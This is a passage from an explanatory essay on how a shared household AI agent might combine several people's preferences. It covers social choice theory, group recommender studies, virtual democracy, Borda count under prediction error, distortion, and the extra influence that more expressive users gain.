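Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person feels does not remove the impossibility if each person's utilities have their own unit and zero point. An agent therefore avoids Arrow's impossibility result only if it can justify comparing people on a common scale. Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives numbers the agent can add, but it violates the third condition, because a new dish on the menu can change how much each person counts in the choice between Thai and pizza.

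Some choices also avoid the problem because of how people's preferences are structured. If the housemates are setting a thermostat, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal, pairwise votes can't form a cycle. The middle person's ideal beats every alternative, and the agent can find it without knowing anyone's utilities.

Researchers sometimes cite Arrow's theorem for the looser claim that no aggregation rule works best everywhere, which may well be true but doesn't follow from the theorem. Nor can we infer from it how satisfied people will be, or how often majority preferences in real households form a cycle.

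### Merging people or merging recommendations

A group recommender can merge its users' tastes into one imaginary person and predict what that person would like, or it can predict each user's score for every option and combine the predictions. In *Bridging the Rift*, Peska, Delic and colleagues (2025) surveyed 110 recent papers and found that the two approaches have grown into separate lines of research, with little overlap in data, aims or the methods used for comparison.

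Averaging three people's tastes and then predicting one score can give the same result as predicting a score for each person and averaging the three scores. This happens, for example, when the agent predicts a score by multiplying each of a person's tastes by how much of that quality a dish has, then adding up the results.

The other rules, such as least misery, approval and turn-taking, need a separate prediction for each person. If chilli adds 4 points to a dish for Ana and takes 4 points off for Chloe, averaging their preferences cancels the effect, and the agent can't predict that a hot curry would make Chloe miserable. An agent that learns from a shared login without tracking who made each choice merges its users in this way before anyone chooses a rule, so it can't use any of these rules.

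A developer can also let a neural network learn how to merge people. Dueñas-Lerín, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Aggregation for Recommending Items to Group of Users*, first trained a network on individuals' ratings. They then froze it and trained a further network to turn a list of group members into one set of tastes. They report that this improved on earlier models on four datasets. (They also cite earlier work in which merging at an earlier stage improved performance with little change in accuracy.)

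No open dataset recorded how groups had voted, so the researchers made up groups of two to ten people by choosing an item at random and then drawing users who had rated it. They scored each prediction by its average squared distance from the members' own ratings. The members' average rating always minimises this distance, so a network scores best by predicting the average, and the test can't show whether the group would have preferred another rule.

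### Combining predicted ratings

A shared agent usually has to combine predictions, because its users haven't rated the options. Baltrunas, Makcinskas and Ricci (2010) studied this case in *Group Recommendations with Rank Aggregation and Collaborative Filtering*. They used collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes, to produce a ranked list for each group member. They then combined these into a group list and compared how well it served each member with how well that member's own list did.

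Their measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives a list a higher score when the things a person likes are near the top. In a common version, the first item counts in full, the second is divided by 1.58, and the third is divided by 2. The total is divided by the total for that person's ideal order. If the group list runs Thai, pizza, sushi, Ana and Ben each get a perfect 1 because the list matches their own rankings. Chloe's total is 2 + 3.2 + 5, or about 10.2, against 14.2 for her ideal order, so she gets 0.72.

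Group recommendation lists did not necessarily become less effective as groups grew. When the system's recommendations for an individual were poor, that person could do better with the group's list than with their own. Group lists also worked better when the members were more alike.

The average of a group's predicted preferences can be a better guide to what one member likes than the prediction for that member alone. Suppose a person's liking for a film is the film's general appeal plus a personal taste, and each prediction adds an independent error. Averaging the predictions blurs the personal tastes but also cancels some of the errors. In this model, the average is the better guide for each member whenever the errors have a larger variance than the personal tastes. With three people, a taste variance of 1 and an error variance of 4, averaging lowers the expected squared error for one person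 from 4 to 2. If the error variance is only 0.5, averaging raises the expected squared error from 0.5 to 0.83.

So an agent that has seen Chloe order only nine times might serve her better by giving some weight to what the household likes. This works only if she resembles the others, and her actual scores are the reverse of Ana's. The result also depends on how good the predictions are, which some tests don't check. In *Coupled or Decoupled Evaluation for Group Recommendation Methods?*, Peska and Malecek describe evaluations that treat the predicted scores as the truth, so a rule can do very well in them while serving people dinners they dislike.

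### What real groups chose

Another approach is to ask people for their individual preferences, then observe what they choose together after a discussion. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (Emamgholizadeh, Delić and Ricci, 2023) used records of 282 people in 79 groups at several European universities. Each person first ranked or rated ten travel destinations. People then formed groups of up to five, discussed the options face to face without seeing their earlier answers, and chose one destination to visit together.

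Emamgholizadeh and colleagues tested how well different rules predicted these decisions from the individual answers. Among the fixed rules, averaging did best and the "most pleasure" rule consistently did worst. A model that learned from other groups' decisions did slightly better than averaging and was right almost 50% of the time. Random guessing among ten destinations would be right 10% of the time. Ten computer scientists who looked at the same ratings and guessed each group's choice were right 37% of the time on average, and the best reached 46%.

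The learned model started from the averaged ratings and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how likely the group was to choose each destination. Because there were so few groups to learn from, adding 1,200 artificial examples improved the model. The researchers made these by shuffling the destinations in real groups' data, assuming that a group's choice depends on its members' scores and not on the names of the places. The model's advantage over plain averaging grew when the researchers deleted some of the ratings, which matters because a shared agent will rarely have a complete set. But among fixed rules, they list statistically significant gains only over least misery and counting favourites, not over averaging.

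Even with everyone's stated preferences for every option, the best methods were wrong about half the time. Some of these errors must occur because discussion changes what people choose. *Widening the Role of Group Recommender Systems with CAJO* (2025) gives the example of a couple who choose furniture together and may end up with something quite different from what either would have chosen alone. An agent that orders without asking skips this discussion, in which people learn from each other, give way, or remember something they hadn't considered.

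The rule that best predicts a group's choice is not necessarily the one the agent should follow. A group may pick Lisbon because one member kept talking about it. Emamgholizadeh and colleagues suggest starting from the predicted choice and then looking for similar options that are fairer.

### How outsiders rated the rules

In 2023 Francesco Barile and colleagues published a survey in which 288 people made 1,152 judgements of restaurant recommendations that these rules made. Each participant saw four invented groups of five friends, with everyone's ratings of ten unnamed restaurants on a scale from 1 to 5. A rule had recommended one restaurant to each group. Participants rated their agreement, from −3 (strong disagreement) to 3 (strong agreement), that the recommendation was fair to everyone, that the members would be satisfied, and that they would agree on it.

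The four groups differed in how much their members agreed. In a uniform group everyone had similar tastes, and in a divergent group everyone's tastes differed. In a minority group one member disagreed with the other four, as Chloe does with Ana and Ben. A coalitional group had two camps.

The best rule depended on the group. Most pleasure was among the best rules for uniform groups and the worst for minority groups. Turn-taking did well for uniform and coalitional groups, while averaging did best for divergent ones. These differences between groups may explain why least misery had looked better in an earlier experiment by the same team, in which all 399 participants judged one small group with a single dissenter. They found least misery fairer than approval or majority. Across the four kinds of group in the later survey, people found least misery less fair than turn-taking.

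If the best rule depends on the group, a system could choose a rule for each group. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, trained a small language model to do this. They took 890 of the survey's judgements and had a larger model, DeepSeek, write short explanations for the scores people had given, producing 5,318 training examples. For a new group, their system works out what each of the six rules would recommend. The trained model then judges each recommendation five times, as if it were five survey participants, and the system presents the recommendation with the best average score. This can take several minutes per group.

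Training changed the models' judgements considerably. One untrained model gave an average fairness score of 1.82, compared with 0.55 from people, while the trained model used in the study gave 0.33. The trained model's scores also varied about as much as people's did. But this test compared only the overall spread of scores, so a model could match people's spread and still misjudge particular groups.

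Waterschoot and colleagues therefore ran a new survey with 284 participants. Each participant judged four groups and saw recommendations from only one source, either a fixed rule or the system that picks a rule.

| Source of the recommendation | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Approval | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Turn-taking | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
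| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Rule picked by the model | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

(The majority rule here takes the commonest rating that each restaurant received, and picks the restaurant for which that rating is highest.)

The system that picks a rule scored highest for fairness and consensus, and turn-taking scored slightly higher for satisfaction. These differences are small compared with the spread of individual answers, which typically varied by more than 1.5 points around each average on a seven-point scale. For coalitional groups, the system scored significantly higher than averaging on fairness and consensus. Waterschoot and colleagues report no significant advantage for the system over turn-taking or least misery, so a developer could use turn-taking and perhaps lose very little.

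The make-up of the group mattered far more than the rule. Waterschoot and colleagues measured this with F values, which compare the variation between conditions with the variation expected by chance, and are around 1 when a condition makes no difference. For perceived fairness, the F value was 49.69 for the group's make-up and a statistically insignificant 1.98 for the rule. The rule had a significant overall effect only on consensus.

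Some of this gap comes from the design of the survey. Every participant judged all four kinds of group but saw only one rule, so differences in how generously people scored blurred the comparison of rules much more than the comparison of groups. Groups who disagree are also, unsurprisingly, harder to please. A household agent can't choose who it serves, so the more useful finding is that the effect of the rule depended on the make-up of the group. This interaction was clearly significant for fairness (F = 5.18).

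The system's own choices followed a similar pattern. Over 16 groups it picked averaging six times, turn-taking four times, least misery and most pleasure twice each, and approval and majority once each. It used only averaging or turn-taking for minority groups, and it used most pleasure only for uniform groups. For the four coalitional groups, it picked a different rule each time. (Without such training, language models that recommend to groups often behave much like the averaging rule, as Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) found in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*)

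### Judging a dinner that someone else will eat

The participants in these surveys were outsiders who predicted how invented people would feel about an unnamed restaurant, and a bad choice would not have affected them. Someone reading the housemates' table might call Thai fair because two out of three people love it, but Chloe, who has to eat it, might disagree.

The ratings were also explicit and correct by definition, because each member's rating of a restaurant was whatever the table said. A shared agent has to estimate these ratings, and the housemates will judge the dinner by what they actually like. These surveys can therefore show which rules look fair when everyone can see the right numbers, but not how well a rule works when some of the numbers are wrong, or how people feel when they learn that the agent guessed their preferences.

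In both the 288-person survey and its successor, the group had already visited the top three restaurants on the rule's list, and participants judged the fourth. This makes turn-taking easier to assess, since three members have already had their pick, but the scores apply to a rule's fourth choice rather than its first.

Evidence from people inside the group is scarcer. Waterschoot and colleagues cite a 2026 study, also led by Barile, in which participants supplied their own ratings and judged the outcome as group members. They report that averaging and turn-taking did consistently well there too. In 2020, Amra Delić and colleagues found that members of real travel groups were generally less satisfied when their group's preferences were more diverse, which agrees with the outsiders' judgement that such groups are hard to please. Emamgholizadeh and colleagues also studied travellers inside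 the group, but they analysed what groups chose, not whether anyone thought the choice was fair.

Adding a sentence explaining the rule made no significant difference to perceived fairness, satisfaction or consensus in either of the surveys that Barile and colleagues ran before 2026. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and two colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people understand the choice. They showed 271 participants examples of groups with one dissenting member, along with recommendations made by averaging, least misery or approval. Some participants got no explanation, some got a sentence, and some got a sentence and a chart.

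Participants then had to predict the rule's choice for a new group, say which change would alter a recommendation, and spot mistaken recommendations. The explanations didn't improve their performance or how well they felt they understood, but the choice of rule affected both. So a rule that is easy to follow may help the housemates notice the agent's mistakes more than a good explanation of the rule would.

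### Members who adapt and members who don't

All six rules start from one set of preferences per person, but people often want different things when they are in a group. In September 2026, Mokhtari and Smits, in *A Flexible Recommendation System for Individuals and Groups*, proposed learning two sets of tastes for each person, one from what they choose alone and one from what they choose with others. Their system classes someone as adaptable if the two sets differ widely and the person's choices in groups are varied. This excludes people whose tastes stay the same in groups, and people whose tastes change but who always choose the same sort of thing in groups.

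The system then gives priority to members whose tastes stay the same, using least misery among them to draw up a shortlist. It ranks the shortlist by the adaptable members' average scores. If nobody's tastes stay the same, the system bases the shortlist on the preferences of members who always choose one sort of thing when they are with others. If everyone is adaptable, it averages all the members' scores.

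Suppose Ana and Ben adapt to company but Chloe doesn't, and their scores from the dinner table reflect their preferences in company. With a shortlist of two, Chloe's scores narrow the options to sushi and pizza. Ana and Ben average 5.5 for pizza and 2.5 for sushi, so the agent orders pizza. With a shortlist of one, the shortlist contains only sushi, so Ana and Ben have no say. The length of the shortlist therefore largely determines how much power a stubborn person has.

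Mokhtari and Smits tested the method on artificial film data. For groups the system had not seen before, and with plenty of data on individuals and groups, 88% of its top-20 lists included a film the group had chosen, against 79% for averaging. With the least data, the "most pleasure" rule did better. For groups the system had seen before, a method that learns about each group directly usually did better. The program that generated the data was set up to include adaptable and non-adaptable people, so the test shows that the method can exploit such differences when they exist. Mokhtari and Smits are now running experiments on real data.

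The proposal also depends on what adaptability means. Someone who orders differently in company may really enjoy joining in, and then loses little when the others get priority. But if Chloe orders Thai with the others only to keep the peace, and otherwise eats all sorts of things with them, the system will class her as adaptable and give her less say because she has been considerate. To avoid this, the agent would need to know why she changed her order, which it can't learn from her orders alone.

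## Voting with predicted preferences

Suppose a Korean restaurant opens near the housemates. None of them has ordered from it, so the agent has no record of how much anyone likes it. The agent could still use their past choices between other dishes to predict where each of them would rank it, then hold a vote using the predicted rankings. Researchers call this virtual democracy. The designers train a model of each person on that person's choices between pairs of example options. When a real decision comes up, each model ranks the options, including ones the person has never seen, and a voting rule combines the rankings.

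*Generative Social Choice* (2023) lists applications to self-driving cars, food donations and kidney exchanges. The work on cars, which Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues published in 2018, had 1.3 million voters. Consulting a separate model of each voter would take too long in an emergency, so the researchers merged the models into one. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tried letting separate models vote on such dilemmas. Each respondent had made only 13 comparisons, too few to model anyone accurately, so the paper gave each country a model and a vote. A household agent has very few voters but may have hundreds of observations of each.

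### Predicted votes on donated food

The best-documented case is a system for 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Shops and canteens donate surplus food, the nonprofit's dispatchers choose a charity to receive each donation, and volunteers deliver it. On a busy day, one dispatcher handles over 100 donations. Choosing a nearby charity shortens the volunteer's drive, but one further away may need the food more.

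*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers modelled the preferences of donors, charities, volunteers and staff. Each person compared about 100 pairs of possible recipients, based on features such as the distance from the donor and the time since the last donation. The models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly.

A few months later, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, published a fuller evaluation with 23 voters. Fourteen of them answered 50 comparisons that the researchers kept out of the training data. The learned models matched 83% of these answers on average, from 56% for one volunteer to 94% for a food-pantry worker. Random guessing would match about 50%, so that volunteer's model barely represented her. A scoring rule she wrote by hand matched 80% of her answers.

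Participants also helped decide how much each group should count. All but one thought influence should depend on a person's role, and on average they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to charities, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. With three staff members and six donors, each staff member had more than eight times as many votes as each donor.

The researchers then ran the system on 1,760 past donations. It spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had. The Gini index, which is 0 if every charity gets the same number of donations and 100 if one charity gets them all, was 42 for the system and 68 for the dispatchers. The system also favoured poorer areas, and its median trip was 5.5 miles, compared with 6.15 for the dispatchers. But choosing recipients at random gave a lower Gini index of 32, so an equal spread doesn't show that the votes were right. The test also couldn't show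 whether the participants would have voted as their models did. In the design *WeBuildAI* describes, a dispatcher makes the final choice from the system's top twelve, and nearly all participants were glad of that.

### Borda count and prediction errors

The food system combines rankings with Borda count. If there are *m* options, each voter gives *m* − 1 points to their favourite, *m* − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. The option with the most points wins.

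| | Thai | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Kahng and colleagues wanted a rule that would usually give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true ones. They described prediction errors with the Mallows model, in which the probability of predicting a ranking is proportional to φ^*d*. Here *d* is the number of pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order, and φ, between 0 and 1, measures the noise. With three dishes and a φ of 0.15, the agent orders about 90% of pairs correctly. It predicts Ana's full ranking correctly 74% of the time, swaps her top two dishes 11% of the time, and reverses her whole ranking about once in 400 predictions.

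They proved that if the average Borda scores of two options are far enough apart, the predicted votes will put them in the right order with probability at least 1 − ε^*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. The designer can make ε as small as they like, but a smaller ε requires a wider gap between the scores. The required gap also depends on how hard the comparisons in the accuracy test were, since getting 90% right is easier when the options being compared are far apart in a person's ranking.

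Many other rules lack this protection. Kahng and colleagues considered rules that follow pairwise majorities whenever those majorities form no cycle, and constructed a case where such rules fail. Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank Thai first and pizza second among ten dishes, while the other 40 rank pizza first and Thai last. Thai then beats pizza by 60 to 40. If the agent swaps a voter's top two dishes 20% of the time, about 12 of the 60 voters who prefer Thai will seem to prefer pizza. The agent will hardly ever make the opposite mistake for the other 40, because it would have to move Thai from last place to above pizza. Pizza therefore wins the predicted vote by about 52 to 48, and adding more voters in the same proportions doesn't help.

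Borda count is stable in this example because it also chooses pizza on the true rankings, where pizza gets 840 points and Thai gets 540. The theorem is about whether Borda count gives the same result when the rankings contain errors, so someone who thinks the 60 should get their way would say that Borda count reliably makes the wrong choice.

### The same vote with three people

The error bound in the theorem shrinks exponentially with the number of voters. If ε is one half, the probability of reversing two well-separated options is below one in 10³⁰ for 100 voters, but the bound is only one in eight for three voters. The gap between two options also cannot be very wide when there are only three dishes. With three voters, three dishes and a φ of 0.15, the inequality behind the theorem gives no guarantee, even if everyone agrees on the best dish and the worst.

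With so few voters and dishes, we can easily check every combination of predicted rankings and calculate how often the agent would choose correctly.

| | Thai wins | Tie for first place | Another dish wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 68% | 10% | 22% |
| Counting favourites | 73% | 19% | 8% |

So an agent that predicts 90% of pairs correctly still orders the wrong dinner more than a fifth of the time under Borda count. If it swaps Thai and pizza in either Ana's or Ben's ranking and makes no other mistake, pizza wins by 4 points to 3. Counting favourites does better in this household. Borda count was more reliable in simulations by Kahng and colleagues with 40 options and 100 voters who had similar tastes. It never reversed a pair when φ was 0.3 or less, and 0.3 is twice the noise assumed here.

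The proof also multiplies the error probabilities of different voters, which assumes that their errors are independent. This is plausible if the agent learns a separate model from each person's own choices, but less so if one language model makes all the predictions. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), for example, a model receives a profile of each survey respondent and predicts how they voted. A model that overestimates how much Ana likes pizza will probably do the same for Ben. If it made exactly the same mistake about everyone, having a thousand voters would protect against error no better than having one.

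### What rankings leave out

Borda count uses only rankings, so it ignores how strongly people feel. In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion, which measures how much total utility a voting rule can lose this way. It is the total utility of the best option divided by that of the option the rule picks, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the rankings. In the usual version, each person's utilities add up to 1.

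Thai looks like a good choice from the housemates' rankings, but sushi could have 2.5 times its total utility. Ana and Ben might barely care which dish they get, with a utility of ⅓ for each, while Chloe has a utility of 1 for sushi and 0 for the rest. Sushi's total would then be 1⅔ and Thai's ⅔, which is the worst case for Thai given these rankings. Pizza is riskier, because if all three care only about their favourite dish, it is worth nothing to anyone and the ratio has no upper limit. Borda count can choose an option like pizza because it gives points for second place, so its distortion is unbounded.

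*Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) explains that with *m* options, any rule that doesn't use randomness has distortion at least on the order of *m*². Choosing the option that is the favourite of the most people achieves this bound, and the best rules that use randomness reduce the distortion to the order of √*m*.

In *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025) studied voting rules that use everyone's true ranking and a possibly wrong prediction to help make up for the missing utilities. They wanted rules that do better when the prediction is right and still limit the damage when it is wrong. They proved that for rules without randomness, a prediction of which option is best overall can't bring a meaningful improvement without giving up that limit.

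The proof uses a menu on which people have different favourites but share a second choice. Suppose Ana's favourite is Thai, Ben's is pizza and Chloe's is sushi, and all three rank ramen second. The agent predicts that ramen is best overall.

- If the agent orders ramen, it may turn out that each person cares only about their favourite. Ramen is then worth nothing to anyone.
- If the agent plays safe and orders Thai, Ana may turn out to have a utility of ¼ for all four dishes, while Ben and Chloe each have ½ for their favourite and ½ for ramen. The prediction was right, and ramen's total of 1.25 is five times Thai's.

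With ten people and eleven dishes in the same pattern, playing safe can make the result about 50 times worse, and this factor grows with the square of the number of dishes.

Predicting everyone's utilities helps more. A rule that uses these predictions can reduce the distortion from the order of *m*² to the order of *m* when they are correct, but the same rule can raise it to the order of *m*³ when they are wrong. A simpler method is to toss a coin to choose between the predicted best option and the option picked by a good ranking rule. The expected total utility is then at least half of what either option would give, but few households would like having dinner chosen at random. These bounds describe the worst case, and real preferences are rarely that difficult. However, the theory assumes that the agent knows everyone's rankings, and a shared agent has to predict those too.

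Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, get much more encouraging results by assuming that people rank options with some randomness. In their model, each voter picks a first choice according to the noisy-choice formula, then picks again from the remaining options until all are ranked. Someone who only slightly prefers Thai to sushi will rank sushi higher nearly half the time, while someone who much prefers Thai rarely will. In a large electorate, the share of voters who rank one option above another therefore partly reflects how strongly people feel.

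If utilities run from 0 to 1, the distortion of Borda count is then at most β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), however many options there are. A β of 3, which corresponds to the 0.3 used earlier for Chloe's scores out of 10, gives a limit of about 3.3, so the group gets at least 30% of the highest possible total utility. Counting favourites can do far worse when there are many options and β is large. Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most pairwise majorities, has the same limit as Borda count, although it belongs to the family for which Kahng and colleagues built their counterexample. A small prediction error can change which option it picks without greatly reducing the group's total utility.

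Alipour and Goyal prove their results for very large electorates in which β is the same for everyone, so three rankings from three housemates won't reveal much about strength of feeling. An agent can also lose this information before the vote. If Chloe chose sushi over Thai in 52 of 100 orders, a predicted ranking that puts sushi first is the same as it would be if she had chosen sushi every time.

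### One utility function for several people

An agent can end up using Borda count without holding a vote. Suppose several people share a login, and the agent fits one utility per dish to all their choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who made each choice. They proved that when there is hidden context, the standard way to learn utilities from comparisons ranks options by Borda count, assuming unlimited data and that every pair of options is equally likely to come up.

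Suppose each housemate contributes equally to the pooled comparisons. Thai beats pizza two-thirds of the time and sushi two-thirds of the time, so its average win rate is 67%. Pizza wins a third of its comparisons with Thai and two-thirds of those with sushi, for an average of 50%, and sushi averages 33%. These are the Borda totals of 4, 3 and 2, divided by 6. A developer who pools comparisons this way is therefore using the Borda count, even without intending to use a voting rule, and people can gain by misreporting their preferences.

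Siththaranjan and colleagues focus mainly on chatbots, which developers often train on comparisons from many people. They imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention them less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grants and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 3.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving them out.

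The learned order matches average utility if people's utilities vary around the average in the same random way for every option, but otherwise it may not. As a partial remedy, the researchers propose learning a range of possible utilities for each option instead of a single number. For the housemates, pizza's range would be narrow and sushi's wide. From the wide range, the agent could infer that someone might dislike sushi, but not who.

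They tested this on a dataset of people's comparisons between chatbot replies, half judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, and didn't tell the model which standard applied. One version of their method attributed 89% of the variation in utility to the replies themselves when trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77% when trained on the harmlessness comparisons alone, and only 53% when trained on both. The lower combined figure indicated that the model lacked relevant information. They also tried judging each reply cautiously, by the low end of its utility range. In another version of the method, this reduced how often the model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. A household agent could use the same approach to avoid dishes that somebody may hate, rather like the least misery rule.

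### Filling in the votes of a public consultation

The largest test of predicted votes comes from online consultations, where participants submit proposals and vote for or against each other's. Nobody can read thousands of proposals, so some platforms predict the missing votes and use the completed table to group like-minded people or summarise public opinion. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) examined how these predictions change the apparent support for proposals. It used ten existing datasets and released data from four consultations, with nearly 90,000 participants, 1.2 million votes and 22 languages.

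They compared methods that copy the votes of similar people, methods that learn a set of tastes for each person, neural networks and language models. Researchers often test such methods by hiding some real votes and counting how many the method predicts correctly. A method can do well on this test and still misrepresent the group. In one of their illustrations, a method predicts 75% of the hidden votes correctly, yet filling in the missing votes with its predictions reduces support for a popular proposal from 80% to 40%.

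Equal accuracy for every group doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose one group supports a first proposal and opposes a second, while another group does the reverse. A method that predicts 50% support for both proposals in both groups is equally inaccurate for each, but it hides their disagreement.

Lequeu and colleagues therefore added three measures of how the predictions affect the whole picture.

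| Measure | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate hit ratio | How many proposals keep a level of support that is statistically plausible, given the real votes | No method reached 95% on any dataset |
| Consensus distortion | How far the predictions shift a proposal's support in the group where they shift it most | At least 21.7 percentage points on average, even for the best method |
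| Community stability | Whether groups of people who vote alike survive once the table is full | At most 22.9 on average, where 100 means that the groups are unchanged |

Accuracy on individual votes was a weak predictor of all three measures. It explained 5% of the variation in the hit ratio, 14% in community stability, and 13% in consensus distortion between political groups. The most accurate method, a neural network, ranked only fifth or sixth on each measure. Giving the methods more votes per participant improved accuracy and reduced consensus distortion but barely affected the other two measures, so more data may not be enough to improve them.

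The size of these distortions is less certain than the finding that accuracy fails to reveal them. Consensus distortion takes the worst-affected group for each proposal and is calculated from hidden votes. A group may have few hidden votes on a proposal, so a handful of wrong predictions could make the distortion large. The hit ratio treats the people who voted on a proposal as typical of everyone. If mostly cyclists voted on a proposal about cycle lanes, a correct prediction of lower support among everyone else could count as a miss.

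In a household, an agent's predictions should be checked against group decisions as well as individual choices. An agent could predict 90% of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's choices correctly but make most of its errors on the dishes they disagree about. If it fills gaps in Chloe's record with what Ana and Ben like, it will also overestimate how much the three agree.

### Acting on a preference nobody voiced

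The main argument for acting on predictions is that they save effort. A dispatcher with 100 donations to place can't consult 23 people about each one, and no citizen will read a thousand proposals. Requiring people to speak up also favours those who have the time. If Chloe is at work when the others choose dinner, leaving her out is itself a choice about how much weight her preferences get. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes learning people's priorities from their past votes and using predicted approvals when they are absent.

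Predictions can also help when the agent asks only some people. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) trained language models on citizens' choices between policy proposals. Adding predicted votes to a sample of citizens' votes gave a better estimate of what the whole population wanted than the sample alone. How well a sample represents everyone depends on how similar people's preferences are. In Micha and Shah's simulations in *Can We Predict the Election Outcome from Sampled Votes?*, 3% of the votes were enough to predict the full result of most voting rules with at least 98% accuracy when voters had similar preferences. When every ranking was equally likely, the accuracy was at most 4%. They also proved that in the worst case, no points-based rule can recover three people's full Borda ranking of seven or more options from the votes of only two of them,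 whichever two the agent asks.

The objection from consent holds that people should decide how others represent them. The participants in the food study knew that their models would vote, helped build them, and could inspect the results. All of them said involving different groups made the system seem fairer. A household agent that learns from old orders usually offers no such knowledge, involvement, or chance to inspect the results. Lequeu and colleagues warn that their framework doesn't justify replacing real participation with predictions. They say predictions can only complement a consultation that is already broad and representative.

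Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a model may represent someone. One charity worker in the food study had a learned model that matched 90% of his answers and a handwritten rule that matched 76%. He chose the handwritten rule because he thought policy should come from principles and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. Counting the learned model's votes would have meant using a representative he had rejected.

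People also change their minds. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that people changed their answers to controversial moral questions about 10% to 18% of the time on average when asked again. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found that many participants changed how much importance they gave to different features of a patient from one session to the next. Some apparent prediction errors may therefore occur because people no longer agree with their earlier answers.

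Asking people what they want can also help them work it out. One volunteer in the food study had sometimes favoured larger charities and sometimes smaller ones, and decided while writing her rule that size shouldn't matter. A staff member prioritised travel time when she compared pairs of charities, but poverty and income when she wrote general rules. Neither had a settled preference that a model could have inferred beforehand.

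A shared agent could announce its prediction and leave time for objections, for example by posting "Ordering Thai at seven unless anyone minds." This takes little effort and lets Chloe correct a vote that the agent cast for her without her knowledge. But if she doesn't reply, the agent's guess is still not a preference she has stated.

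## How people who express more gain more influence

If Chloe rarely replies to the agent while Ana orders through it, corrects it and tells it what she thought of dinner, the agent will soon have much more information about Ana than about Chloe. An expressive user is someone who gives the agent more evidence of their wishes than others do, or more forceful evidence. Users can gain influence in either way without being dishonest, whereas deliberate exaggeration is dishonest. They can also gain influence honestly by controlling the device or account the agent works through.

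### Counting observations instead of people

Suppose Ana and Chloe are choosing between a comedy and a thriller. Ana's true utilities are 9 for the comedy and 3 for the thriller, and Chloe's are 1 and 9, so the thriller is better for the pair, with a total utility of 12 against 10. They share a login, and for each film the agent has 90 ratings of similar films from Ana and 10 from Chloe. If the agent fits a single utility per film by minimising the squared error, its estimate will be the average rating, which is about 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 for the comedy and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.6 for the thriller.

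This is a weighted sum in which each person's weight is their number of observations. Ana counts nine times as much as Chloe, although nobody decided that she should. With these utilities, the comedy wins whenever Ana supplies more than four-sevenths of the ratings.

Pooling comparisons has a similar effect. Fitting one utility per option to the pooled comparisons amounts to a Borda count, so someone who supplies three times as many comparisons as another person in effect casts three times as many ballots. If there are three options and people always choose what they prefer, anyone who supplies more than two-thirds of the comparisons gets their favourite, whatever the others want.

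When several people share an account, its list of recommendations may suit some of them and contain nothing for at least one other. Verstrepen and Goethals (2015) called this the dominance problem in *Top-N Recommendation for Shared Accounts*. They studied item-based recommenders, which score a new film by adding up its similarity to each film in the account's history. Suppose a new comedy has a similarity of 0.1 to each of Ana's 90 comedies, and a new thriller has a similarity of 0.5 to each of Chloe's ten thrillers. The comedy scores 9 and the thriller 5, so a few comedies that Ana might quite like can push a thriller that Chloe would love off the list.

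Their fix scores each film against the part of the history that supports it best, and adjusts for the size of that part. If the agent divides by the square root of the number of films in that part, the comedy scores 9/√90, or 0.95, and the thriller scores 5/√10, or 1.58. Dividing by the number of films would favor small parts too much, because a new film could then top the list by closely resembling one film that somebody played once. The agent doesn't need to know who watched what, or when.

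Verstrepen and Goethals report that their method had advantages on several datasets, but they tested it on artificial households. Jing and colleagues point out that Verstrepen and Goethals made each shared account by merging the histories of two randomly chosen users. Random pairs rarely reproduce the combinations that recur in real homes, such as a parent and a small child. Merging also leaves fewer accounts with more data in each, which alone can change a recommender's accuracy.

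### Equal weights with unequal knowledge

If the agent can tell Ana and Chloe apart, it can estimate each person's utilities separately and give both a weight of 1. This removes the nine-to-one advantage but leaves a smaller one, because a careful agent doesn't take a short record at face value. It starts from a typical score, say 5, and moves towards the person's own average as the number of observations, *n*, grows:

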